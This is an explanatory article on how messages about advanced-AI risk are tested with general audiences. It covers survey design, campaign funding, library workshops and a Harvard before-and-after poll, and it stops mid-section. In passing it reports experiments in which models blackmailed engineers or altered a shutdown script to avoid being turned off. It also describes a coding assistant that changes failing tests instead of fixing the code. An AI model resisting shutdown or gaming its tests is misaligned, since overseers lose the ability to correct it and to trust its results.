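# Testing public messages about transformative AI with general audiences

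## What is tested, by whom and for what purpose

Message testing means showing people a talk, an article, a video or a slogan and recording how they respond, to judge the message or choose between several. Advertisers and election campaigns have long relied on it. In recent years, campaign groups, universities and survey researchers have used it to test messages about what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might be able to do in future, whether people could lose control of it, and what governments should do in response. Some tests take place in lecture halls and libraries, where organisers question the audience before and after the event. In online tests, paid participants read a few pages and fill in a questionnaire.

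Message tests often produce conflicting results. A warning about human extinction can come last when people rank it against other warnings, yet still shift the opinions of those who read it. Much of the conflict arises because testers measure different things.

### The terms and what they carry

Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted the term to describe the size of the effect and leave open what kind of machine would cause it. AI that could do most of the paid work people did in 2016, at similar cost, would count. So would a surveillance technology that reshaped civilisation, even if it had no other use.

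Superintelligence is a narrower idea. Karnofsky cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect far better than humans at thinking in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. All these terms are imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists four rival definitions of transformative AI and calls each somewhat ambiguous.

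Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Researchers sometimes call their estimate of this risk "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. The slang reached the general public in September 2026, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a widely read post. According to the Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then learned that leading AI researchers debate a 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher chance of catastrophe.

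A campaigner who picks one of these terms has already made part of the argument. "Transformative AI" could be good news, while "existential risk" is bad news to anyone who knows what it means, though many listeners probably do not. "Superintelligence" has become especially ambiguous. In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing. The order kept the old legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, including an ordinary film recommender. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that California's governor told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Anyone who now asks Americans whether they fear superintelligence has to explain which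 kind, and even then some respondents may associate the word with a political party.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys public attitudes to charitable causes and AI, tested names by splitting about 2,100 US adults into three groups, who rated a name alone, a description without the name, or both together. On its own, the name "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well and "existential security" did poorly, although their descriptions overlap heavily. Most names scored lower than their descriptions, mainly because more people rated the names neutrally.

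In a separate pilot with about 1,400 US adults, Rethink Priorities tested mild and blunt descriptions of several causes. The blunt description of AI safety mentioned the extinction of humanity, while the mild one mentioned research and regulation. Blunt descriptions generally did worse, but a pandemic item that mentioned the destruction of humanity did as well as its mild version. Because the paired descriptions differed in several words at once, Rethink Priorities could not tell which words people disliked.

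Researchers have called the same kind of decision-making software an "algorithm" in one study and "artificial intelligence" in the next. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) describes two experiments on whether the label changes people's judgements, and warns that loose labelling can make findings harder to replicate.

Word choice does not always change people's views, though. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave US participants neutral explainers about language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like wording (nobody understands "how they think") or plain wording ("the mechanisms behind them"). The wording had little or no effect on views about losing control of AI, replacing human workers or the value of safety testing. Another group read published articles warning of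 catastrophe, and their views shifted substantially. The final sample was 815 people, including 97 in the catastrophe group. The study took place in one sitting, so the effect of hearing a word for years remains unknown.

### What a test can measure

Someone who hears a warning about AI can respond in at least six ways that matter to a tester. They may understand the argument better, feel more concerned, revise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, rank AI higher or lower among national problems, change their mind about a policy, or take some action such as signing a petition. These responses do not necessarily occur together.

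| Outcome | Question | Before the talk | After the talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Why might an AI system resist shutdown? | "It would get angry" | "It couldn't finish its task if it were off" |
| Concern | How worried are you about AI, from 0 to 10? | 4 | 7 |
| Estimated probability | What is the chance that AI causes human extinction this century? | 30% | 10% |
| Priority | Where does AI rank among ten national problems? | 8th | 8th |
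| Policy support | Should the law require safety tests for advanced AI? | Unsure | Yes |
| Action | Have you contacted a politician about AI in the past month? | No | No (asked a month later) |

Ruth's answers are consistent. She had picked up her 30% guess from films, and she lowered it after the speaker explained how engineers might catch a dangerous system. She worries more because the remaining danger now seems real to her. AI stays in eighth place because her rent and her mother's care matter more to her. An organiser would call the evening a success if the survey had asked only about worry, but would conclude that it had backfired if the survey had asked only about extinction.

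Real respondents split in similar ways. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorizes the reasons people gave for disagreeing with it. Among them, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them accepted that it may pose other risks. Others, who may still have found the danger believable, thought different threats were more pressing.

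Careful surveys ask about different attitudes to AI separately. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults, with separate questions on worry, the chance of extinction within 10 and 50 years, regulation, a pause on some research, and whether AI would do more harm than good. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured perceived probability, confidence and global priority separately at a Harvard talk.

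Communications professionals often measure whether people like a message, notice it or find it more compelling than another. These measures can give different results. In a Rethink Priorities survey of about 1,200 UK adults, pandemic preparedness was among the best-liked causes but drew relatively little interest in learning more. Attention is an even cruder measure. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid shutdown. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and then drew 10 million views. This was a kind of message test with clicks as the outcome, and it didn't show what viewers came to believe.

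### The vocabulary of testing

The organisers of Ruth's library talk ran a before-and-after survey, which put the same questions to the same people before and after the talk. The weakness of this method is that answers can change for other reasons. If the talk ran over two evenings a week apart and a frightening AI story filled the news in between, the organisers would want a comparison group of people who answer the same questions at the same times but hear no talk, or one on an irrelevant topic. If worry rises by three points in Ruth's audience and by two in the comparison group, the organisers can attribute about one point of the rise to the talk.

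Even a comparison between groups is unreliable if people chose their own group, since those who attend a talk on AI may already be changing their minds. A randomised experiment assigns messages by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Hou and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, in which every participant answered questions, read a randomly assigned packet, and answered more questions on the same topics. No group went without a packet, so the people who read neutral explainers are the natural comparison for those who read about catastrophe.

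A placebo message has the same form as the real one but leaves out the relevant content. Ruth's librarian might ask the same speaker to talk for the same length of time about the history of printing. If worry about AI also rose after that talk, the argument about AI could not have caused that rise, but the questionnaire might have. Rethink Priorities used a similar check when it compared names, including "Positive action", a vague and pleasant phrase that few people would object to, as a baseline for the others.

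Self-selection is the distortion that arises when people choose whether to attend or answer. Ruth came because she was curious. Her brother-in-law, who thinks the subject is hype, stayed at home, and a man who disliked the talk left before the second questionnaire. A demand effect is a change in answers caused by respondents guessing what the researcher wants to hear. Ruth liked the speaker and could tell which answer would please the speaker.

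Both distortions probably affect a chatbot run by AIGSI and AISGF, two linked campaign organisations that list "automating persuasion" among their methods. The chatbot presents arguments that AI might kill everyone. Users who arrive through adverts rate how far they have changed their minds, from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"), and the average rating is nearly 5. People who click on such an advert and then stay to argue are unusual, and they give their rating to the side that has just been arguing with them. The change is also self-reported, with no earlier answer to check it against, and the scale's labels do not specify its direction.

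Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues, not what they think about it. Ruth's eighth place is a measure of salience in this sense. Marketers can use the word differently. Yanni, who asked on the Effective Altruism Forum who was testing AI safety messages, uses it to cover which messages people remember and attribute correctly. A claim that a campaign "raised salience" could have either meaning.

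### Who runs the tests, and what they want

Campaign groups test messages to find the ones that win people over. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants to close what its founder calls an awareness gap. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a larger nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, launched a campaign in February 2026 that could spend up to $8 million. Hardin (2026) wrote in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the campaign aims to "rally people" behind regulation.

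Communications foundations apply marketing methods to the same cause. The Seismic Foundation, set up by marketing veterans, worked with the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations on *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In it, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) observe that most people favour regulating AI but rank it low among public problems. When salience is low, they argue, elites and institutions settle policy without much regard to the public. They therefore openly look for messages that will mobilise people and create "policy demand". Extinction came last by that standard among the themes they tested, though a theme could do badly on it and still be true, well understood and widely believed.

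Polling firms and survey organisations want an accurate picture of a whole population. They recruit by quota and weight the answers, counting some people's replies more heavily so that the sample matches the country on traits such as age, education and party. Rethink Priorities also wants other organisations to use its results. It has a good argument for testing rather than guessing, because when it opened prediction markets on six of its own comparisons before releasing the answers, the forecasters got two right.

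University researchers mostly want to establish cause and effect. Hou and colleagues thought it worth publishing that human-like language had little or no effect, because its critics had assumed an effect without measuring one. That finding would have been less useful to a campaign looking for a slogan. Volunteers who organize a library talk usually have the simpler aim of finding out whether the event was worth the effort, and they rarely have the money for a comparison group.

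### Informing, persuading and who pays

For about a decade, donors who were worried about AI catastrophe focused on elite institutions. In spring 2026, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer described a shift towards the general public. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced video makers on condition that 60% of their output during the fellowship dealt with AI's effects on society. FLI had funded 30 content projects, and its application form mentioned spending $100,000 a month. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration reached 1.6 million. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, said he wanted to expose viewers to a range of views, and he himself leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

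The pro-industry side also pays for messages. In a hostile press release based on WIRED reporting, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project accused Build American AI of placing undisclosed adverts with left-leaning influencers. Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of a political fund with backers in the AI industry. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had likely been paid for largely pro-industry posts, some of which attacked "AI doomers".

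Estimates of how much money backs the AI safety side vary widely and come mostly from its opponents. The New York Post publicised a report that put spending by a network around Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion. The technology blog Pixel Envy, in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, called the Post's presentation deceptive.

A paid-for message can still be true, but the payer's aim affects what counts as a good result. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, a research group, made "inform, not persuade" the first of five rules it drew up during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to The Communication Initiative's summary of the rules, communicators should help people understand the evidence, leave the decision to them, and be open about their own motives. In Times Higher Education's *Unvarnished truths bridge divides. But where can you get them?*, a researcher from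 the centre describes how communicators move from informing to persuading in small steps, by making a "helpful" selection of data, leaving out an uncertainty, or telling a tidy story.

A lecturer who set out to inform could be content that Ruth's answer fell from 30% to 10%, if she now had better reasons for it. A campaigner trying to raise alarm would see the drop as a setback. Experts disagree so widely about the number that neither can mark her answer right or wrong, but a tester can check whether she understands the argument and the main objections to it.

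Many organisations try both to inform the public and to influence policy. On its *Communications* page, the Future of Life Institute promises accurate information and deeper understanding, while its advertising campaign is aimed at new laws. In *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026), the institute announced a $487,000 grant to the Bureau for reporting meant to raise awareness and influence policy, though the institute has no editorial control over the reporting.

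Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, told followers that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. To support that claim, he would need evidence beyond funding that the messages changed opinion, which message tests try to supply. A more substantial complaint is that the campaigns overstate the science. The Inquirer reported that most AI experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Merve Hickok, who heads the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the paper that money on both sides has polarised policymakers at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need attention.

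Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives delay regulation by talking up future catastrophe, much as tobacco companies did by calling for more research. Talk of catastrophe makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and the companies look indispensable. Kayser-Bril notes that in September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the companies' voluntary rules. The sequence is suggestive, but the motive is inferred, and Kayser-Bril thinks opportunism is more likely than a plan. The charge also fits company executives better than groups such as ControlAI, because the industry's political funds are spending heavily to defeat those groups' demands.

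Some campaigners have since moved towards the harms that critics wanted them to discuss. FLI's adverts focus on jobs, children and pride in skilled work, and Trippenbach and colleagues recommend similar themes. This approach answers part of Kayser-Bril's complaint but conflicts with the Winton Centre's rule about motives, because an audience that hears only about jobs may not learn that the sponsor's founding worry was extreme risk. A tester could find out whether this matters to people by telling a random half of the audience who paid for the advert and why.

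## How public events on AI are run and how audiences are recruited

The AI Safety Awareness Project is a US nonprofit that teaches the public about the medium- and long-term risks of AI, mainly through free 60- to 90-minute workshops. The presenter gives a short talk, demonstrates what current AI systems can do, asks the audience to forecast what will happen next and leads a discussion. Universities, professional associations and local enthusiasts run similar events. This project is a useful case because it has put its slides, invitations and staff training online.

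### A workshop that volunteers can copy

In an early call for volunteers, issued under the name AI Safety Awareness Foundation, the organisers wrote that effective AI policy starts with an educated constituency. They wanted local people to lead the workshops and said no prior knowledge of AI was needed, because volunteers would guide the discussion and keep participation balanced rather than teach. The group would supply slides, questions and training. This makes a workshop easy to repeat in a new town, but the volunteer leading it may be unable to correct a slide or answer a technical question.

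The AI Safety Awareness Project had hoped to hold workshops in every major US city on 27 April 2025. It announced the day as its largest multi-city series so far, with 90-minute sessions around the country and an online session for people who had no workshop nearby.

Libraries became important partners. In autumn 2025 Seattle Public Library scheduled four one-hour workshops for older adults at different branches, though it cancelled the first. Emily B. announced the series on the library's blog and passed on the project's reading list. The list includes a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone; *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress; and Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, about the harm AI does now. By December 2026 the project had worked with six state libraries and the city library systems of Chicago, Seattle and Oakland, according to Chi Hack Night's *Online* (2026), the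 notice for a talk to a Chicago civic technology group.

In Hawaii the project ran an AI Safety Week with more than ten partners from 27 April to 1 May 2026. In *Hawai‘i AI Safety Week* (2026), the Hawaii State Public Library System invited students, professionals and anyone curious to free events on four islands. On the Monday, the project's *AI Safety Week O’ahu Events* included a general workshop on where AI was going and sessions on policy, data privacy and "AI for Kūpuna", which taught elders (kūpuna) to avoid scams. The project repeated three of these sessions later that week, as listed in *AI Safety Week Maui Events* (2026) and *AI Safety Week Kauaʻi Events* (2026).

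Partner organizations brought in their own audiences. AARP, the US association for older people, and a group named Tech Savvy Teens co-hosted the scam session at ʻAiea Public Library, according to Hawai'i AI Safety Week's *AI for Kupuna* (2026). Between workshops on the Big Island, the project held a lunch where the county and two other local organizations helped people with their devices (*AI Safety Week Big Island Events*, 2026). Every event took place during the day on a weekday, so retired people could easily come, but many people with daytime jobs would have needed their employer's permission.

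The AI Safety Awareness Project tried to hand its events over to library staff for October 2026. In *Libraries at the Forefront of AI*, it hoped for hundreds of conversations in hundreds of libraries. Andres Ramirez, its director of partnerships, explained the plan to librarians in a September webinar, WebJunction's *Intentional AI conversations at your library* (2026). Staff could choose from ready-made discussions that the project had graded from introductory ("Child Safety & AI") to advanced ("10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety"). The introductory level also included a discussion with a more alarming title, "Why Are We Sprinting Off The AI Cliff?". Nobody seems to have published a count of the libraries that took part.

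### One session, step by step

Hawaii's labour department hosts the slides for the general workshop, the AI Safety Awareness Project's *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?* They probably come from a workforce symposium on 25 June 2026, not from AI Safety Week. Ramirez was due to open that symposium with a 45-minute talk by video link, according to the attendees' guide, the Hawaiʻi AI Workforce Readiness Symposium Series' *AI Strategy Deep Dive* (2026). He had given a talk with almost the same title to library staff in May, WebJunction's *Where is AI in 2026, and Where is it Going?* (2026), and a slide near the end of the Hawaii set still invites people to lead discussions "at your branch". Using all 56 slides in 45 minutes would leave less than 50 seconds for each.

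The presenter begins with two loose definitions of AI, asks the audience which behaviours show intelligence in a person, and gives a history from the thermostat to ChatGPT. The presenter then explains training by comparing it to teaching someone to recognise dogs by showing them lots of pictures. The learner can soon pick out a dog but cannot say exactly how, and nobody has written down step-by-step rules.

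The next part covers how fast AI is progressing. A chart shows the longest tasks that successive models could handle, measured by how long they take a human, from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to more than 16 hours for Claude Mythos in April 2026. Two AI-generated videos, from March 2023 and February 2026, show the progress to people who don't like charts. The presenter mentions benefits such as tumour detection, then quotes company heads and politicians on how big AI will be. The politicians include Democrats, Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders, which may stop listeners from associating the subject with one party.

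The presenter then divides possible problems into those AI makes worse, those it creates, and those in which people lose control of it. A live demonstration by CivAI, a nonprofit that builds them, covers the problems AI makes worse. For the problems AI creates, the presenter asks the audience to imagine a machine that can do whatever a capable person can, and then asks whether companies would still hire people and whether anyone would recreate a dead relative. The presenter also asks whether we should create AGI at all.

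The presentation covers loss of control last. The presenter asks people to imagine starting work at a kindergarten where the children are in charge, and to say whether they could take over. The adult represents a superintelligence. The presenter then explains why an AI system might resist shutdown, which the slides describe as a strategy for reaching a goal, not a desire.

At several points the presenter puts up a forecasting question, the audience guesses, and the presenter reveals an estimate from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts.

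| Question to the audience | Estimate revealed |
|---|---|
| Will an AI system scam someone before 2030 without instructions to do so? | 99% |
| When will most Americans know someone who has dated an AI? | January 2032 |
| Will unemployment among recent US graduates exceed 20% before 2030? | 30% |
| Will an AI system copy itself across the open internet like a virus before 2030? | 80% |
| Will an AI malfunction cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032? | 80% |

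The slides describe these as market answers, but Metaculus pools forecasts and has no trading. A slide in the version for library staff, the AI Safety Awareness Project's *AI Safety & Libraries* (2026), is more misleading. It gives 13 December 2027 as the expected date of the first AGI, but links to a question about "weakly general" AI, which is a less demanding standard.

Other evidence in the workshop is also weaker than it sounds. Under a heading about self-preservation "in real life", the presenter describes language models that blackmailed engineers and a model that altered a script meant to shut it down. Both happened in experiments that researchers had set up to test for such behavior. Another slide gives 14.4% as researchers' average estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI, without giving the median. A minority of very high answers can pull such an average well above the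 typical answer.

If people left this workshop more worried, a tester could not tell which part had caused it, such as the blackmail, the forecast about graduate jobs or a conversation with the person in the next seat. Someone who answers 80% after seeing that figure on a screen may only be remembering it.

### Attendance and the missing evaluation

Luma, the booking website that the AI Safety Awareness Project uses, publishes guest counts for many events. It listed 26 guests for the New York session of the April 2025 series, the AI Safety Awareness Foundation's *Where is AI in 2025 and where is it going?* It listed two for the Project's workshop of the same title in Phoenix and one for the Project's Kansas City workshop, which used a video call. Some later events were much larger. The Project's 2026 workshop in New York had 67 guests, and an online session it ran that May had 121. A session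 in a Los Angeles university library, *AI and The Future of Everything*, had 11. These counts come from online registration, so they may include people who never came and omit people who walked in.

In January 2026 the project told library staff that it had run more than 50 workshops for more than 1,000 library patrons, or about 20 people per workshop. Neither the project nor its partners seem to have published attendance figures for the Hawaii week.

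The workshops have no published evaluation either. The slides link to a survey, and the library discussions have a feedback form, but the project does not appear to have released results from either, and no outside researcher seems to have studied the effects. The survey link comes near the end, just before a suggestion to call senators and representatives. The slides have no questionnaire at the start, so the survey probably cannot establish what people thought when they arrived. The forecasting exercise could partly fill that gap with almost no extra work. If participants wrote their guesses on a card before seeing the Metaculus estimate, the organisers would have a record of each person's starting expectations.

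### Who comes through each channel

No organiser seems to have published a breakdown of its audience by age, education or prior opinion, so the likely audiences below are inferences from each event's location, time and invitation.

| Channel | Likely audience | Likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Luma and Meetup | People who already follow technology events | People with no interest in technology |
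| Public libraries | Older people, regular library users, jobseekers | People at work during daytime sessions |
| Employers and community partners | Staff and members invited by an organisation they know | People who belong to no such organisation |
| University and bookshop mailing lists | Students, graduates, keen readers | People with less formal education |
| Street approaches | Passers-by who had not planned to discuss AI | People in a hurry or wary of strangers |
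| Paid online panels | People who answer surveys for money | People who rarely go online |

Event sites make it easy to recruit people who are already involved. On Meetup, the AI Safety Awareness Group Fresno offered practice in technical safety research as well as general education, so members who had joined for the research would also see the invitation to the public workshop. The AI Safety Awareness Group Austin also advertised on Meetup but met in a branch library, where regular visitors might notice the event too. Organizers can also reach technical people through professional associations. IEEE's *Virtual AI Safety workshop & discussion* (2026) describes online sessions that a project volunteer with a computer science degree led for an engineers' association in May and June 2026.

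Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic in October 2026 where people from AI start-ups, large technology companies, research nonprofits and activist groups discussed how to prevent the collapse of civilisation. This was an extreme case of self-selection, and a survey of the attendees would reflect San Francisco's AI circles much more than the public.

Libraries bring in people with more practical concerns. Librarians in New York have taught patrons about the dangers of letting AI write their cover letters, according to American Libraries' *Exercising Agency with AI*. Someone who wants help with a job application may never have considered whether AI could escape human control. Local broadcasters can widen the audience further. Hawaiʻi Public Radio, for example, listed the Honolulu workshops in its events calendar (*Hawaii Statewide AI Safety Week*, 2026).

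Recruiting through employers can reach people who would not attend an event on the subject in their own time. The organisers of the Hawaii symposium asked participants to bring knowledge of their organisation's priorities, and set aside the afternoon for choosing an AI use and making a 90-day plan. The morning programme included an introduction to AI safety. This format reduces one kind of self-selection, although people planning to adopt AI are hardly typical of the public.

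University events, such as the Harvard talk where the audience answered questions before and after, usually draw on students, staff and subscribers. Some universities try to reach a wider audience. The University of Portland's *In Dialogue with AI* (2026) is a series of six free evening lectures for "people of every age", with no background required. For the University of Michigan's *AI Guardrails Panel*, the organisers planned a statewide livestream and a discussion kit for public libraries.

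Paid panels give researchers more control over the mix of participants, because they can set quotas for age, sex or party, but participants engage with the material much less than they would in a workshop. Wilson, who later helped to plan the April 2025 workshops, ran an online pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes with material about catastrophic risk. Most reported more concern afterwards. The pilot is useful evidence about the effect of brief reading, but people willing to do that may not be willing to attend an evening event. Organisers who want a live audience that resembles the whole population can invite randomly selected residents, though this costs far more than posting an event listing.

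### How a title filters the audience

The project advertised two of its library workshops very differently. At a Chicago branch it offered *Intro to AI (general audience)*, a one-hour session on what AI could do and where it might be in 36 months. At a branch in Mesa, Arizona, it offered *Public AI Safety Workshop*, subtitled "AI And the Intelligence Explosion". The Mesa invitation promised playful thought experiments about the singularity, reward hacking and instrumental convergence. It stressed that people needed no coding background, but those terms probably appeal most to people who already know them. A nervous beginner might prefer the Chicago session.

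Some audience filters are deliberate. For its *LLM Evaluations Workshop*, the project wanted people with Python programming experience, and 17 guests were listed on Luma. At the close of the Hawaii week, people at the *Hawai'i Statewide AI Safety Symposium (O'ahu)* (2026) could choose between "SuperIntelligent AI" and "AI & Healthcare" for their first session. A survey run in only one of those sessions would reach only people who had chosen its topic over the other.

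In a weekly series, people decide each week whether to return, so the audience becomes more self-selected. The online series of May 2026 opened with the general workshop, continued with "The AGI Transition" and closed with "Superintelligent AI and Loss of Control". Those who returned for the last evening had chosen a session with loss of control in its title. If they were more worried than the first evening's audience, some of the difference would be due to other people dropping out. The AI Safety Awareness Project extended the format to six sessions in June, adding data privacy, policy and the testing of AI models.

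The project's most common invitation appeals broadly by mentioning jobs, crime, AI companions and the effect on daily life. It leaves out extinction, although the talk covers it. This should bring in more people who have not made up their minds, which is good for a test, but someone who came to hear about jobs may get a warning about the end of humanity. Telling people in advance would fit the Winton Centre's advice to be open about motives.

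An organiser could measure the effect of a title fairly easily by sending the invitation to a random half of a mailing list under one title and to the other half under another. When registering, everyone would answer the same question about how worried they were about AI. Any large difference between the two groups would therefore exist before the talk began.

### Handling questions, and what people ask

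An open microphone is the simplest way to take questions. It lets people speak in their own words and reply to the answer, but it favours confident speakers, and one long speech can use up the time.

In a moderated session, someone chooses which questions get answered. At an online meeting about AI in January 2026, the Public Library Association (PLA, 2026) had people type questions into a box and vote for those they wanted answered. Voting brings up concerns that many people share, though early questions have more time to collect votes. The meeting also had a less orderly chat, where one participant objected that having criticisms of generative AI is not the same as being ignorant about it, and another asked who owns the answers when patrons use ChatGPT in a private browser window.

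In the afternoon of the Hawaii symposium, experts moved between small tables and answered questions. This suits people who would never speak in front of a full room, but different tables may get different answers, so a test would need to record who sat at which table.

Organisers can also collect questions beforehand. The project trains library staff with a list of things patrons commonly say, then asks them what else they have heard. Some entries are doubts about the technology, such as that AI is "just autocomplete", that it makes mistakes or that it's all hype. Others are about what can be done, such as whether people could turn AI off and whether AGI is inevitable. Patrons also ask why anyone is developing AI if it does so much harm, and whether it would be better to concentrate on "the real harm" than on the future. The last question resembles Kayser-Bril's complaint about the extinction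 debate. The project does not report how often patrons raise each concern, so the list does not show which is most common.

The slides for the general workshop also include questions about AGI. People want to know whether it would be conscious, whether it would need a body, and whether ChatGPT is already AGI. A speaker who prepares for these questions can answer them more accurately, though a prepared list may also leave less room for unexpected ones.

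AI Safety Zambia (2026) held its first public meetup in Lusaka in June 2026 for students, educators, creative workers and software developers. The explanation of why chatbots make convincing false statements led to a lot of discussion. A graphic designer worried that beginners would rely on AI before they had mastered their craft, and an educator asked about students who stop thinking for themselves. A writer wanted AI safety to include culture, fairness and representation. Most of the concerns in the organiser's account were about skill and dependence rather than catastrophe.

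Some facilitators do not try to settle disagreements. A guide for libraries from Programming Librarian (2026) recommends dialogue on divisive subjects to build empathy and civic capacity, even if it does not immediately resolve a conflict. By that standard, a discussion could succeed without changing anyone's opinion about AI. The question period also complicates a test of persuasion, because it is part of what the audience hears and it changes from one evening to the next.

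### Conversations with strangers across the United States

In 2026 an activist travelled from Chicago to Berkeley by bicycle and train, interviewing people along the way about AI and the future. Most had not signed up for an event or a survey. The activist later published some impressions online. These are anecdotes, without a fixed list of questions or a count of answers, but the people interviewed included some that workshops rarely reach, such as the city clerk of Danville, Iowa, a town of about 900.

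Few of the interviewees from outside the technology world knew what the newest AI systems could do, but many were willing to believe that machines would soon be more intelligent than people. Almost all of them were concerned once they had thought about the next ten years. They often mentioned the water that data centres use, but tended to drop the point when the interviewer told them it was not a big problem. They seemed to care more about jobs and the loss of meaning.

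When the interviewer asked whether AI might go rogue and kill everyone, people tended to agree, without much emotion, that it was possible. They reacted far more strongly when asked to imagine a world in which machines did all the work, everyone was well looked after, and nobody needed them. The interviewer judged that most of them found this more upsetting than human extinction.

There are good reasons to treat these reactions with caution. The interviewer sometimes argued with people and sometimes led them step by step from superhuman AI to its dangers, and a stranger in the street may agree just to be polite. The interviewer was also the only judge of how upset people were. But the reaction to losing one's purpose surprised the interviewer, who thought the fully automated world sounded quite good, so the interviewer's wishful thinking probably doesn't explain it.

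The wording may explain part of the difference. People can say whether extinction could happen without picturing it, but for the question about purpose they were asked to imagine living in a particular world. It would be fairer to describe both futures in equally personal detail and choose at random which one each passer-by hears.

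## Before-and-after surveys and votes at live events

A few organisers of talks and debates on AI have recorded their audiences' views before and after the event and published the results. The most detailed figures come from a survey at a Harvard University book talk in March 2026. Debating series use a simpler method, in which the audience votes on a motion at the start and again at the end, and the side that gains votes wins.

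### The Harvard book talk

The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that an AI system far more capable than people would wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and helps run its science education, led the conversation on stage. Kestin and Soares then wrote up the survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

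Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), the talk began with mad scientists who breed clever "razor crabs" and plan to put them in charge of robots, factories and weapons. The crabs stood for AI systems, which engineers train without designing their inner workings. Soares argued that training rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want, and that a system can satisfy the stand-in without doing what people want. For example, a coding assistant told to repair a program that fails its tests will sometimes change the tests instead. Soares expects a much more powerful system to go wrong in the same way with far worse results, and wants governments to halt work on superintelligence while keeping chatbots, self-driving cars and medical AI.

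Kestin then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised objections collected beforehand from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models may interpret human goals better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares describe the conversation as two-sided. Kestin raised opposing points, but nobody was on stage to argue that Soares was wrong.

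People answered the survey anonymously after scanning a code or typing in a web address. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that AI companies would go ahead largely without outside interference. Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoints to calculate averages.

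| Answer | Description given to respondents | Value used in averages |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | More likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | Near certain | 97.5% |

The ranges made the question easier for a general audience but made the results less precise, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. A change from 59% to 61% would count as a 20-point rise, while a change from 41% to 59% would not register.

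The question also makes an assumption about companies, so a person who thinks governments will step in could give a high answer and still expect humanity to survive. Soares makes the same distinction about the book when he tells the audience that its title "starts with 'If'".

Respondents also rated their confidence in that estimate, said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and gave their occupation or affiliation. The priority question used the wording of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. After the event, Kestin and Soares repeated all four questions and added a fifth about how much people had heard of the argument "before today".

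### What changed during the evening

About 180 people attended. 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 people. About half of the 89 worked outside academia and another 13 were retired. Only four were undergraduates.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher answer the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The study's abstract gives more prominence to the median, the middle person's answer, which rose from 50% to 70%. The median changed much more than the mean because it could only move from one answer option to the next, and a few people near the middle were enough to move it. The share who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%, a net gain of seven people.

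People who knew less about the subject moved more. The counts below follow from the percentages in the study.

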